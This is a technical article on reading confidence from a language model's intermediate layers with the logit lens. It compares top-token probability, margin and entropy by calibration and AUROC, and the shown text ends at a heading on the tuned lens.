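# Reading a language model's confidence from its intermediate layers: top-token probability and entropy compared

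## What can be read at each layer, and what it can be a sign of

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. It calculates these probabilities from the vector that its last layer produces. The vectors from earlier layers have the same shape, so researchers can apply the same final step to them to see what the model would predict if it stopped partway.

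Two numbers commonly measure a model's confidence in a prediction read from an intermediate layer: the probability of the most likely token, and the entropy of the whole distribution, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. An engineer might use either number to stop the computation early on easy words, while someone checking the model's output might use it as a warning of wrong answers. A number that works well for one purpose can be useless for the other.

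### From text to a distribution

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. Common words usually become one token and rarer words several. For example, "Colosseum" becomes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,560 entries and passes through 34 layers (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, *MicroLens*, 2026).

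Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives; each adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After layer ℓ it is

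$$h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $u_k$ is whatever layer $k$ added. Because everything is addition, a later layer can remove something from the stream only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. So what is in the stream at layer 15 may be gone by layer 30.

Three operations turn the last vector, $h_L$, into probabilities. The first is the final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard size. In its older form, LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts by learned amounts. Llama 2 and other recent models have RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. The second operation is the unembedding,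 a matrix $W_U$ that holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the normalised vector gives each token a score, its logit. Last comes the softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L), \qquad p_L(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 1. The softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 keeps their order the same but raises the first token's probability to 0.98. The scale of the logits therefore affects how confident the distribution looks, but not which token is predicted. This effect of scale causes much of what goes wrong when reading confidence from intermediate layers.

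### The logit lens

The simplest way to read an intermediate layer is to apply the same three operations to it, with nothing changed:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This is the logit lens. It needs no training and uses the model's final normalisation, with its learned weights. Since $h_L$ is $h_\ell$ plus the updates from the layers above, the lens is the final readout without those updates. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) presents the formula this way. Training fits the unembedding only to the last layer, so readings from early layers [can be poorly calibrated](#), according to *The Latin Substrate* (2026).

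Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, followed one sentence through the 12 layers of a small GPT-2: "Hinton is a prominent figure in the field of artificial intelligence and deep learning." At the word "figure", the lens ranks "in" as the top token from an early layer through the last, and the token's probability rises to nearly 100%. At "artificial", the model also arrives at the right word, "intelligence", but with a low probability, which seems reasonable given how many nouns could follow.

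On other prompts, intermediate layers rank a word highly that the model does not go on to write, so a strong reading there is not necessarily the model's decision. In a workshop run by Lincroft and her co-workers, a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the line "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last layer's top token was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

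The 2020 blog post that introduced the logit lens found that GPT-2's intermediate distributions made intuitive sense and gradually approached the final one, often getting close well before the last layer. Very early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech, and later layers gave better ones. In a passage that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", however, the second "plasma" became the top guess only in the very last layers, although simply copying the earlier phrase would have produced it. These findings came from reading plots of a few passages by eye, and the author warned that the lens shows only some of what the vectors contain.

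Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, cut Wikipedia passages at random points and used the tuned lens, a trained variant of the logit lens, to track the top token at every layer of four models. By the last layer, roughly 60–80% of the early top tokens had been replaced. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than three quarters of the top tokens came from the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, compared with about a third of the final predictions. These results support the general picture of early guesses that later layers refine, but the first guesses seem to depend more on which tokens are common in English than on the prompt.

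Reading a token from a layer also does not show what the model does with it. Zahedi and colleagues used another variant of the lens to study questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. They could read the state at two positions in the text, but editing it changed the answer at only one. Kongmanee points out that a poor lens reading does not prove that the answer is absent from the layer, since another method might still extract it.

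### Three targets for a confidence score

A score from layer 20 means little until someone says what it should predict. Three targets are common.

The first is final-token agreement, meaning that the top token at this layer is also the top token at the last layer. Checking this requires a full run of the model but no external ground truth, and it is the relevant test for someone who wants to stop early without changing the output. Gupta and colleagues report its opposite, the "decision flip rate". *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines a stricter version, the earliest layer from which the top token matches the last layer's and stays that way. Under this definition, layer 15 does not count if the token matches there, loses its place at layer 18 and returns at layer 25.

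Next-token correctness is whether the layer's top token matches the next token in a real text. It requires no labeling, because the text already contains the answer. But most sentences could continue in several ways, so a sensible prediction counts as an error if the writer chose another word.

The reading can also be a sign of whether the model's answer to a question is correct. This is usually what people mean when they ask whether a model is confident, and it is the hardest of the three to assess. Answers often run to many tokens, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that logits give the likelihood of the next token and do not necessarily capture meaning. Someone also has to grade the answers. When Huang and colleagues graded GPT-3.5-turbo's trivia answers by word overlap with a reference answer, the pass mark affected which uncertainty measure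 looked best. The likelihood of the response did worse than the other measures with a pass mark below 0.2, and better than all of them with a pass mark above 0.8.

Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this because the next token is the letter of the chosen option, so the token is correct exactly when the answer is. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) chose the format for their layer-by-layer study, *Calibration Across Layers*, partly because it leaves less ambiguity about what the output means. However, some of the probability goes to tokens that are not options. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that the raw probabilities of the option labels gave misleading calibration because they partly reflected whether the model had understood the task. Excluding the other tokens and rescaling the option probabilities made the estimates meaningful.

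A case from *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) shows how the targets come apart. After "The capital of France is", the right next token is "Paris" with a leading space; "Paris" without the space is a separate token. Under the paper's own readout, the version without the space reaches first place around layers 20–25 and then drops sharply, and the version with the space wins. A confident reading at layer 22 would have been right about France and wrong about both the next token and the final token. (The logit lens shows no such peak on this prompt, so the finding may belong to the readout as much as to the model.)

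The same thing can happen to a score over a whole set of prompts. The four prompts below are invented, and the score is the probability of layer 20's top token.

| Prompt | Layer 20 | Last layer | Text continues | Agreement | Next token right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | Sydney, 0.95 | Sydney | Canberra | yes | no | no |
| The capital of France is | Paris, 0.90 | Paris | home (to…) | yes | no | yes |
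| The author of *Emma* was | the, 0.30 | Jane | the (daughter…) | no | yes | yes |
| Seventeen times nineteen is | a, 0.25 | 333 | 323 | no | no | no |

The score correctly predicts final-token agreement in every case. The top token matched the final token in both cases with high scores and changed later in both cases with low ones. However, the score does not indicate whether the model's answer is right. The highest score belongs to Sydney, a wrong answer that was the top token by layer 20 and remained so through the final layer.

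### Calibration and ranking

There are two standard ways to judge a score, and they test different properties.

Calibration asks whether the number means what it appears to mean. If a score is calibrated, then among all the predictions with a confidence of 0.7, about 70% are right. What counts as "right" depends on the target, so the same score can be calibrated for agreement and overconfident about answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $N$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions:

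$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is an example with 100 invented predictions.

| Average confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.095. The top bin is overconfident and the bottom bin is underconfident, but the two errors do not cancel because the formula uses absolute values.

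Ranking is about whether right predictions tend to score higher than wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the table of four prompts, the AUROC is 1 for final-token agreement. For answer correctness, the score puts two of the four pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.5. For next-token correctness, it puts one of three pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

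Amit and colleagues distinguish between an AUROC that pools cases from all of a model's responses and one that compares cases only within a single response. A score can do well on the pooled AUROC just by being higher for easy prompts than for hard ones, even if it can't be used to find the mistake within any one answer.

A confidence score can rank predictions well and still be badly calibrated. If six of ten predictions are right, each with a confidence of 0.95, and four are wrong, each with a confidence of 0.85, then every right prediction ranks above every wrong one and the AUROC is 1. But the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37, mostly because the predictions at 0.85 are never right. If all ten had a confidence of 0.6, the ECE would be zero, but the score would not separate right predictions from wrong ones. More generally, any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order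 doesn't change the AUROC but can raise or lower the ECE.

Ranking is enough for many uses. Someone who can test thresholds on past data does not care whether the best one is 0.6 or 0.97. Calibration matters when a decision depends on the number itself, for instance when a system must send a question to a human if the chance of error exceeds 5%.

Entropy can be used in the ranking test with its sign reversed, so that low entropy counts as high confidence. Testing its calibration is harder because entropy is not a probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it ranges from 0 to about 10.8 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), so a value of 1.2 nats can't be compared directly with how often the model is right. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) instead compares a model's average entropy with a quantity in the same units, its average log loss, which is the negative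 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is a sensible test, but it doesn't measure how often the top token is right. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, and each follows at exactly that rate. The entropy and the average log loss are both 0.50 nats, so the model passes, while its top token is right 80% of the time.

Computing an ECE for entropy requires first fitting a mapping from entropy to observed accuracy, on data separate from the test set. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes several mappings. Simple rescaling puts the values between 0 and 1 but doesn't relate them to accuracy. Binning uses the accuracy observed within each range of entropy. If 62% of the held-out predictions with an entropy between 1.0 and 1.5 nats were right, a new prediction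 in that range gets a confidence of 0.62. Isotonic regression fits a curve on which confidence never rises with entropy. The centred variant in that benchmark makes the relation strict, which preserves the original ranking. The resulting ECE depends on both the entropy and the mapping, so comparing it with the ECE of top-token probability is fair only if a mapping has been fitted to the probability too.

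## What top-token probability and entropy each measure

Top-token probability keeps one number from the next-token distribution and ignores how the remaining probability divides among the other tokens. Entropy depends on every token in the vocabulary. A third score, the margin, uses the two most likely tokens. If $p_1$ is the largest probability in the distribution and $p_2$ the second largest, then

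$$\text{top-token probability} = p_1, \qquad \text{margin} = p_1 - p_2, \qquad H = -\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

The surprise of token $v$ is $-\ln p(v)$. It is zero for a token with probability 1, 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 nats at 0.01. Entropy is the average surprise, with each token weighted by its probability. It may be easier to read as a number of equally likely options. An even choice among $k$ tokens has an entropy of $\ln k$, so 1.39 nats corresponds to an even choice among four. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, the maximum entropy is $\ln V$. *Top-b* (Halder and Dabre, 2026), a paper on a method for sampling text, includes a proof.

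### Expected accuracy and expected log loss

Suppose a model is calibrated in the strong sense that whenever it outputs a distribution $p$, each token $v$ comes next with frequency $p(v)$. Top-token probability $p_1$ is then the expected accuracy of the greedy guess, which is always the top token.

Entropy matches the log loss, the surprise of the token that actually came next. Token $v$ comes next a fraction $p(v)$ of the time and costs $-\ln p(v)$ each time, so the expected log loss is

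$$\sum_v p(v)\,\big(-\ln p(v)\big) = H$$

If the next token were drawn from the model's distribution $p$, someone who knew only $p$ would make the fewest errors on average by guessing the top token, with an expected error rate of $1 - p_1$. They would get the lowest expected log loss, $H$, by using $p$ itself as their forecast.

Both interpretations fail if the model is miscalibrated. If it gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but they follow 60% and 40% of the time, the greedy guess has an accuracy of 0.6 instead of 0.9, and the average log loss is 0.98 nats, while the entropy is only 0.33. Predicting accuracy requires only the top token's probability to be right, while predicting log loss also depends on the other tokens' probabilities, most of which are tiny and hard to check.

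### How much entropy a given top probability allows

Fixing the top probability at $p$ leaves entropy free to vary, but only within limits. To find them, split the choice of the next token into two stages. The first settles whether it is the top token, and the second, if it isn't, settles which of the other $V-1$ tokens it is. The entropies of the two stages add up:

$$H = h(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

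Here $h$ is the binary entropy, the entropy of a choice between two outcomes, and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other tokens after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. $H_{\text{rest}}$ is largest when those tokens are equally likely, which gives the upper limit:

$$H \le h(p) + (1-p)\ln(V-1)$$

No token has a probability above $p$, so no token has a surprise below $-\ln p$. Entropy is the average surprise, so it can't be below that value either, which gives the lower limit $H \ge -\ln p$. A distribution reaches this limit when it consists of $k$ tokens with a probability of $1/k$ each.

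When $p$ is at least 1/2, a tighter lower limit applies. $H_{\text{rest}}$ can't be negative, so $H \ge h(p)$, with equality when a single token has all the remaining probability. Equality is impossible when $p$ is below 1/2, because that token would then be more likely than the top one.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limits in nats are:

| Top-token probability | Lowest entropy | Highest entropy |
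|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 3.86 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 6.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 8.68 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 10.06 |

Top-token probability and entropy can differ only slightly when the model is nearly certain. A distribution with a top probability of 0.99 has an entropy of at most 0.16 nats, and any distribution with an entropy below 0.16 nats has a top probability of at least about 0.96. The two scores can disagree much more at a top probability of 0.9, where the entropy can be higher (1.41 nats) than that of a distribution that gives four tokens 0.25 each (1.39 nats).

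With only two options, the top probability $p$ determines the entropy, because $\ln(V-1)$ is zero and the upper and lower limits are both $h(p)$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, $h(p)$ falls steadily from 0.69 to 0, and the margin, $2p-1$, rises steadily from 0 to 1. Top probability, entropy and margin therefore rank any set of cases identically by confidence and have the same AUROC. An experiment on yes-or-no questions that rescales the probabilities over "yes" and "no" can't show that one of these scores ranks better than another.

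Top-token probability and entropy can rank distributions differently by confidence even when there are only three options. The distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) has a higher top probability than (0.55, 0.45, 0), but also a higher entropy (0.95 nats against 0.69).

Some methods divide entropy by $\ln V$ to get a number between 0 and 1. This doesn't affect rankings within one model, but it makes typical values very small. The sampling method of Halder and Dabre uses both scores. It keeps a token if its probability is at least $1 - b(1 + H/\ln V)$ times the top probability, where $b$ is a constant, so higher entropy lets in more tokens. When they ran Gemma-3-4B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the average entropy was between 0.16 and 0.18, depending on the sampling method. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and $b = 0.3$, an entropy of that size would lower the cutoff only from 0.70 to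 about 0.695 of the top probability, so the entropy term has almost no effect at a typical position.

### A worked disagreement

The following three distributions over 50,000 tokens put the scores at odds.

| Distribution | Top-token probability | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one token at 0.9, the rest evenly over 49,999 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.41 |
| B: two tokens at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
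| C: one token at 0.4, six at 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.75 |

From most to least certain, the order is A, B, C by top-token probability; A, C, B by margin; and B, A, C by entropy.

About 93% of A's entropy comes from its tail, the tokens other than the top one, which share a tenth of the probability. Each of these tokens has a probability of about 0.000002 and a surprise of 13.1 nats, so together they contribute 0.1 × 13.1 = 1.31 nats. The top token contributes 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.095 nats.

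If the model is calibrated, the greedy guess is right 90% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B. The log loss in A is 0.11 nats 90% of the time and 13.1 nats the other 10%, while in B it is always 0.69 nats. A is the more certain case for someone who needs a single guess, but B is more certain for someone compressing text, because the log loss determines how much storage the next token takes.

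The two measures also disagree when the tail is more realistic than an even spread over the whole vocabulary. If the remaining 0.1 of A's probability is spread evenly over only $k$ tokens, A's entropy is $0.325 + 0.1\ln k$, which exceeds B's once $k$ reaches 40.

The margin ranks B and C in the opposite order from the other two scores. In B the two leading tokens are tied, whereas in C the top token is four times as likely as any rival, despite its low probability. Under the softmax, $p_1/p_2 = e^{z_1 - z_2}$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the logits of the two leading tokens. A margin near zero when $p_1$ is large means that these logits are almost equal, so a small change to either could change the top token. The margin may therefore help predict whether later layers will change the guess. It adds little when the top probability is high, because a top probability of 0.9 already limits the margin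 to between 0.8 and 0.9.

### What none of the scores can separate

Imagine a model that gives four tokens a probability of 0.25 each after every one of these prompts:

- "The village church dates from the year 17", where the model has no information about the church and the four tokens are different digits.
- "For breakfast she had", where the four tokens are different foods.
- "How many months are in a year? Answer:", where the four tokens are "12" and "twelve", each with and without a leading space.

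In every case the top probability is 0.25, the margin is zero and the entropy is 1.39 nats. But the answer about the church is probably wrong, any breakfast is acceptable and the number of months is right whichever token the model picks. No other formula applied to these four probabilities could tell the cases apart, because the probabilities are the same. The cases differ in what the tokens mean and what the model has learned.

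Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe aleatoric uncertainty as coming from the data, for example when an open-ended prompt has many good replies. Further training can't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, and looking up documents or training on relevant text can reduce it. They consider this division too crude for language models, partly because both kinds affect the same token distribution, where they are hard to separate.

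A low top-token probability doesn't show whether the other likely tokens are wrong answers. In an example from Halder and Dabre, a model assigns "4" a probability of only 39.75% after "2+2=". Covering 90% of the probability takes 14 tokens, including the wrong answers "5" and "1". The top probability could be just as low if the other tokens were spaces or different ways of writing four.

Different spellings are the easiest of the three problems to fix, because one can add up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing. Suppose "Paris" has probability 0.45 with a leading space and 0.45 without it, and a third token has 0.1. Merging the two spellings raises the top probability from 0.45 to 0.90 and lowers the entropy from 0.95 to 0.33 nats. The drop of 0.62 nats equals the entropy of the choice between the two spellings (0.69 nats) times their combined probability (0.9).

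Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. A method called semantic entropy samples several answers, uses a second model to group those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. Ou and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. For Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, its AUROC for answer correctness was 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.58 and 0.59 for the average entropy of the answer's tokens. For Qwen3-4B, semantic entropy did worse, with 0.75 compared with 0.83 for token entropy. The gains on Llama may partly come from sampling several answers, since the experiment didn't separate this from the grouping by meaning.

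### Comparisons at the final layer

Most comparisons of probability and entropy use the last layer and test how well each predicts whether the model's whole answer is correct. An answer usually has several tokens, so the researcher must combine their scores into one, for example by adding or averaging them or by keeping only the largest. How the scores are combined often matters more than whether they are probabilities or entropies.

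*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) provides an unusually clean comparison because it combines both scores in similar ways. The researchers tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, including a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems) and BBH (a mixed set of reasoning problems). The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers drew equal numbers of right and wrong answers five times and averaged the results. The AUROCs below are averages over the nine models.

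| Score over the whole response | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.611 | 0.690 | 0.593 |
| Mean entropy | 0.618 | 0.693 | 0.594 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.667 | 0.790 | 0.636 |
| Sum of entropies | 0.671 | 0.786 | 0.636 |

When both are averaged or both are totaled, top-token probability and entropy differ by at most 0.007, which is within the variation between draws. Switching from averages to totals adds 0.04 to 0.10.

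There is a mathematical reason to expect probability and entropy to do about equally well here. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the log probabilities, and taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking. The product is therefore equivalent to adding up the surprise of each token the model wrote, while the sum of entropies adds up the surprise one would expect at each position. Over hundreds of sampled tokens, the actual and expected totals tend to be close. (The probabilities in this test are those of the tokens the model wrote, which are the top tokens only if it always picks the most likely one.)

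The totals do better partly because they reflect length. Every extra token lowers the product of probabilities and raises the sum of entropies, and wrong answers on GSM8K and MATH tended to be longer. Li and colleagues found that the advantage shrank when right and wrong answers were closer in length, as they were for most models on BBH. Part of a total's high AUROC therefore comes from longer answers being wrong more often, a pattern that token count alone would also capture.

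The scores differ more for individual models, but neither is consistently better. For Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, the sum of entropies had an AUROC of 0.649 over the whole response, compared with 0.603 for the product of probabilities. When only the tokens of the final answer were scored, mean entropy had a higher AUROC than mean probability for Llama-3.1-8B (0.721 compared with 0.687) but a lower one for Qwen2.5-7B (0.493 compared with 0.535).

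The choice of tokens can matter even more. For the DeepSeek-R1 model on GSM8K, the mean probability of the final answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.764, while the mean over the whole response had 0.565. For Gemma-2-9B, the whole response did better, with 0.556 against 0.504 for the final answer. A model that has just worked out "19" will usually write "19" as its final answer with near certainty, even if the reasoning was wrong. On GSM8K, the ECE for the answer tokens' mean probability was 0.494. With half the answers right, this implies an average confidence of about 0.99, so the ranking depends on tiny differences between probabilities close to one.

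The same benchmark appears to show that entropy is better calibrated. On GSM8K the ECE was 0.332 when the researchers used one minus the mean entropy as a confidence, compared with 0.419 for the mean probability. But on this scale a perfectly calibrated even choice between two tokens gets 0.31, although the greedy guess is right half the time. The lower limit derived above shows that the error always goes the same way:

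$$H \ge -\ln p_1 \ge 1 - p_1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 - H \le p_1$$

This confidence is never higher than the top-token probability. On a set where models are overconfident, a lower confidence score will tend to have a smaller expected calibration error (ECE) even if it is no more informative.

### A large gap that comes from aggregation

Ou and colleagues' results look much more favourable to entropy. They compared four scores that need only one answer from the model. MaxSeqProb is the probability of the whole answer, and perplexity is based on the average log probability of its tokens. The other two are mean token entropy and a score called MaxTokProb. The table gives each score's AUROC for short TriviaQA answers and for GSM8K answers with written reasoning.

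| Task and model | MaxTokProb | MaxSeqProb | Perplexity | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.476 | 0.676 | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.590 | 0.847 | 0.821 | 0.825 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.580 | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.581 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.532 | 0.597 | 0.606 | 0.590 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.501 | 0.708 | 0.644 | 0.657 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 0.515 | 0.664 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
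| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.535 | 0.591 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.565 | 0.703 | 0.614 | 0.623 |

Mean entropy outperforms MaxTokProb by more than 0.2 for both Qwen models on TriviaQA. Perplexity, which like MaxTokProb uses only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, does about as well as entropy, so the weakness is specific to MaxTokProb.

The likely cause is that MaxTokProb, as its name suggests, keeps only the largest token probability in the answer. Suppose a right answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and a wrong one has 0.30, 0.98 and 0.999. The wrong answer starts with an unlikely token, but that token makes the rest of the name easy to predict. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer a much higher score, 0.85 to 0.29, but taking only the largest gives the wrong answer the higher score, 0.999 to 0.99.

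The results for longer answers fit this explanation. On HumanEval, where each answer is a Python function, MaxTokProb for Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 with no variation, as happens when every answer gets the same score. Almost any program contains at least one token the model was certain of, such as a closing bracket, so the largest probability would be close to 1 for every answer.

### When the results favour each score

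Excluding MaxTokProb, the fairest comparison in this benchmark is between perplexity and mean entropy, since both average over tokens. On short TriviaQA answers, perplexity does better for three of the four models. The largest gap, 0.047 for Llama-3.2-1B, is well above the reported error of less than 0.01. On GSM8K with reasoning, mean entropy does better for all four models, but by no more than 0.013, and the reported errors are about 0.02 to 0.03. Li and colleagues also found that mean entropy does slightly better than mean probability on long responses.

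Some evidence supports using log probability on short factual answers, and weaker evidence supports using entropy when averaging over long reasoning. But when Ou and colleagues had the models reason before answering the TriviaQA questions, mean entropy was slightly ahead of perplexity for both Qwen models and slightly behind for both Llama models. HumanEval is too small to show which is better, with only 164 problems and errors of 0.04 to 0.05 on the AUROCs. On GSM8K, the total probability of the response led mean entropy by 0.05 to 0.08. It is a stronger choice than either average for long reasoning, provided that longer answers are also more often wrong in the setting where one plans to use it.

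## Choosing how to turn an intermediate layer into probabilities

At the last layer, top-token probability and entropy come from the model's own output distribution. At an intermediate layer, they depend on the readout, the method that turns the layer's vector into probabilities. Changing the readout can change the two scores and which prompts look more certain than others. The logit lens is the simplest readout. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens, published in July 2026, replaces the later layers with an average of their effects.

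### Why the logit lens misreads layers

The logit lens applies the unembedding to a vector that lacks the later layers' updates, although the unembedding was trained only on vectors that include them. One problem is that the missing updates may not average to zero. Suppose the layers above layer 10 lower only the logit of "the", by 3, on every input. The lens at layer 10 then overstates the odds of "the" against any other token by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that a network can come to rely on the average update as a constant.

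The directions a model uses to represent information also drift between layers. If layer 10 stores "Paris" along one direction and later layers rotate it by 60 degrees, the unembedding picks up only half of the signal at layer 10, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Belrose and colleagues looked for drift by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers, which record how the entries of the vectors vary together. The matrices were less similar for layers that were further apart, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those just before it. A few entries with very high variance, called rogue dimensions, make the drift worse because they appear at some layers and not at others. In Pythia-12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there.

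How well the logit lens works depends on the model. It works reasonably well on GPT-2. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models from 2022, its top token in more than half of the layers is often the token the model has just read. In those cases, a high top probability would measure how strongly the layer's vector still resembles its input.

Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias, meaning its tendency to favour some tokens over others regardless of the prompt. They averaged the lens's distribution over many positions, did the same for the final distribution, and compared the two averages by their KL divergence:

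$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

This is the extra log loss from forecasting with $q$ when the tokens come from $p$. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even though the test kept the model's last layer in place. A bit is 0.69 nats. A loss of 4 extra bits means the lens's average probability for a typical token is too low by a factor of 16. For comparison, the final distributions of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the study differed by 0.0068 bits.

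With a bias this large, a change in the lens's distribution from one layer to the next may not reflect anything the model has computed about the prompt. Anyone who knew the direction of the bias could predict much of the change.

### The normalisation as a hidden temperature

The final normalisation causes a separate problem, one that affects confidence directly. For a model with RMSNorm, the logit of token $v$ is

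$$z_v = \frac{u_v^{\top}\,\Gamma h}{r(h)}$$

where $u_v$ is the token's row of the unembedding, $\Gamma$ holds the learned weights of the normalisation and $r(h)$ is the root mean square of the vector's entries. Dividing all logits by one number is exactly what a temperature does. The logit lens therefore applies a temperature of $r(h)$, and this differs from layer to layer and from token to token.

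Doubling the whole vector leaves the probabilities unchanged, since $r(h)$ doubles too. But adding a component that favours no token over any other increases $r(h)$ and flattens the distribution. Suppose only two tokens have any real probability and their logits differ by 3, so that the top one has a probability of 0.95. If an added component doubles $r(h)$ without favouring either token, the difference falls to 1.5 and the top probability to 0.82. If a later layer removes the component, the top probability returns to 0.95, even though nothing that distinguishes the two tokens has changed.

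Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) derive this indirect effect of normalisation in *Surrogate Fidelity*. The effect was small when they deleted sentences from prompts and measured the change at the last layer. It could be much larger between layers 10 and 30 of the same run, where the vector changes far more, but they did not test this.

A wrong scale can reverse the order of two cases' scores, not just inflate or deflate every score. For example, suppose case A has two tokens with logits of 1 and 0.9, while case B has one token with a logit of 1 and 1,000 tokens with a logit of 0. All other tokens in both cases have negligible probability.

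| Temperature | Top probability, A | Top probability, B | Entropy, A (nats) | Entropy, B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.003 | 0.69 | 6.91 |
| 0.11 | 0.713 | 0.899 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.957 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

By both scores, A is more certain at temperature 1 and B is more certain at 0.1. B has a large gap between its top token and each other token, but there are so many others that together they outweigh the top token at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature widens the gap until the number of other tokens no longer matters.

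B looks more confident by top-token probability at temperatures below about 0.130, but by entropy only below about 0.102. Between those temperatures the two scores disagree. In the row for 0.11, for example, B's thousand other tokens still share a tenth of the probability, which keeps its entropy high. Some disagreements between the scores at an intermediate layer may therefore come from the scale of the readout.

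The top token is the same in every row, so a test of which token the lens predicts can't detect a wrong scale. The AUROC can still change, because the order of the cases changes. Fitting a non-decreasing curve from finished scores to accuracy can't restore the right order, so the temperature has to be corrected before the softmax. With only two options, a shared temperature can't reorder the cases, but one that varies with $r(h)$ still can.

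### How the tuned lens works

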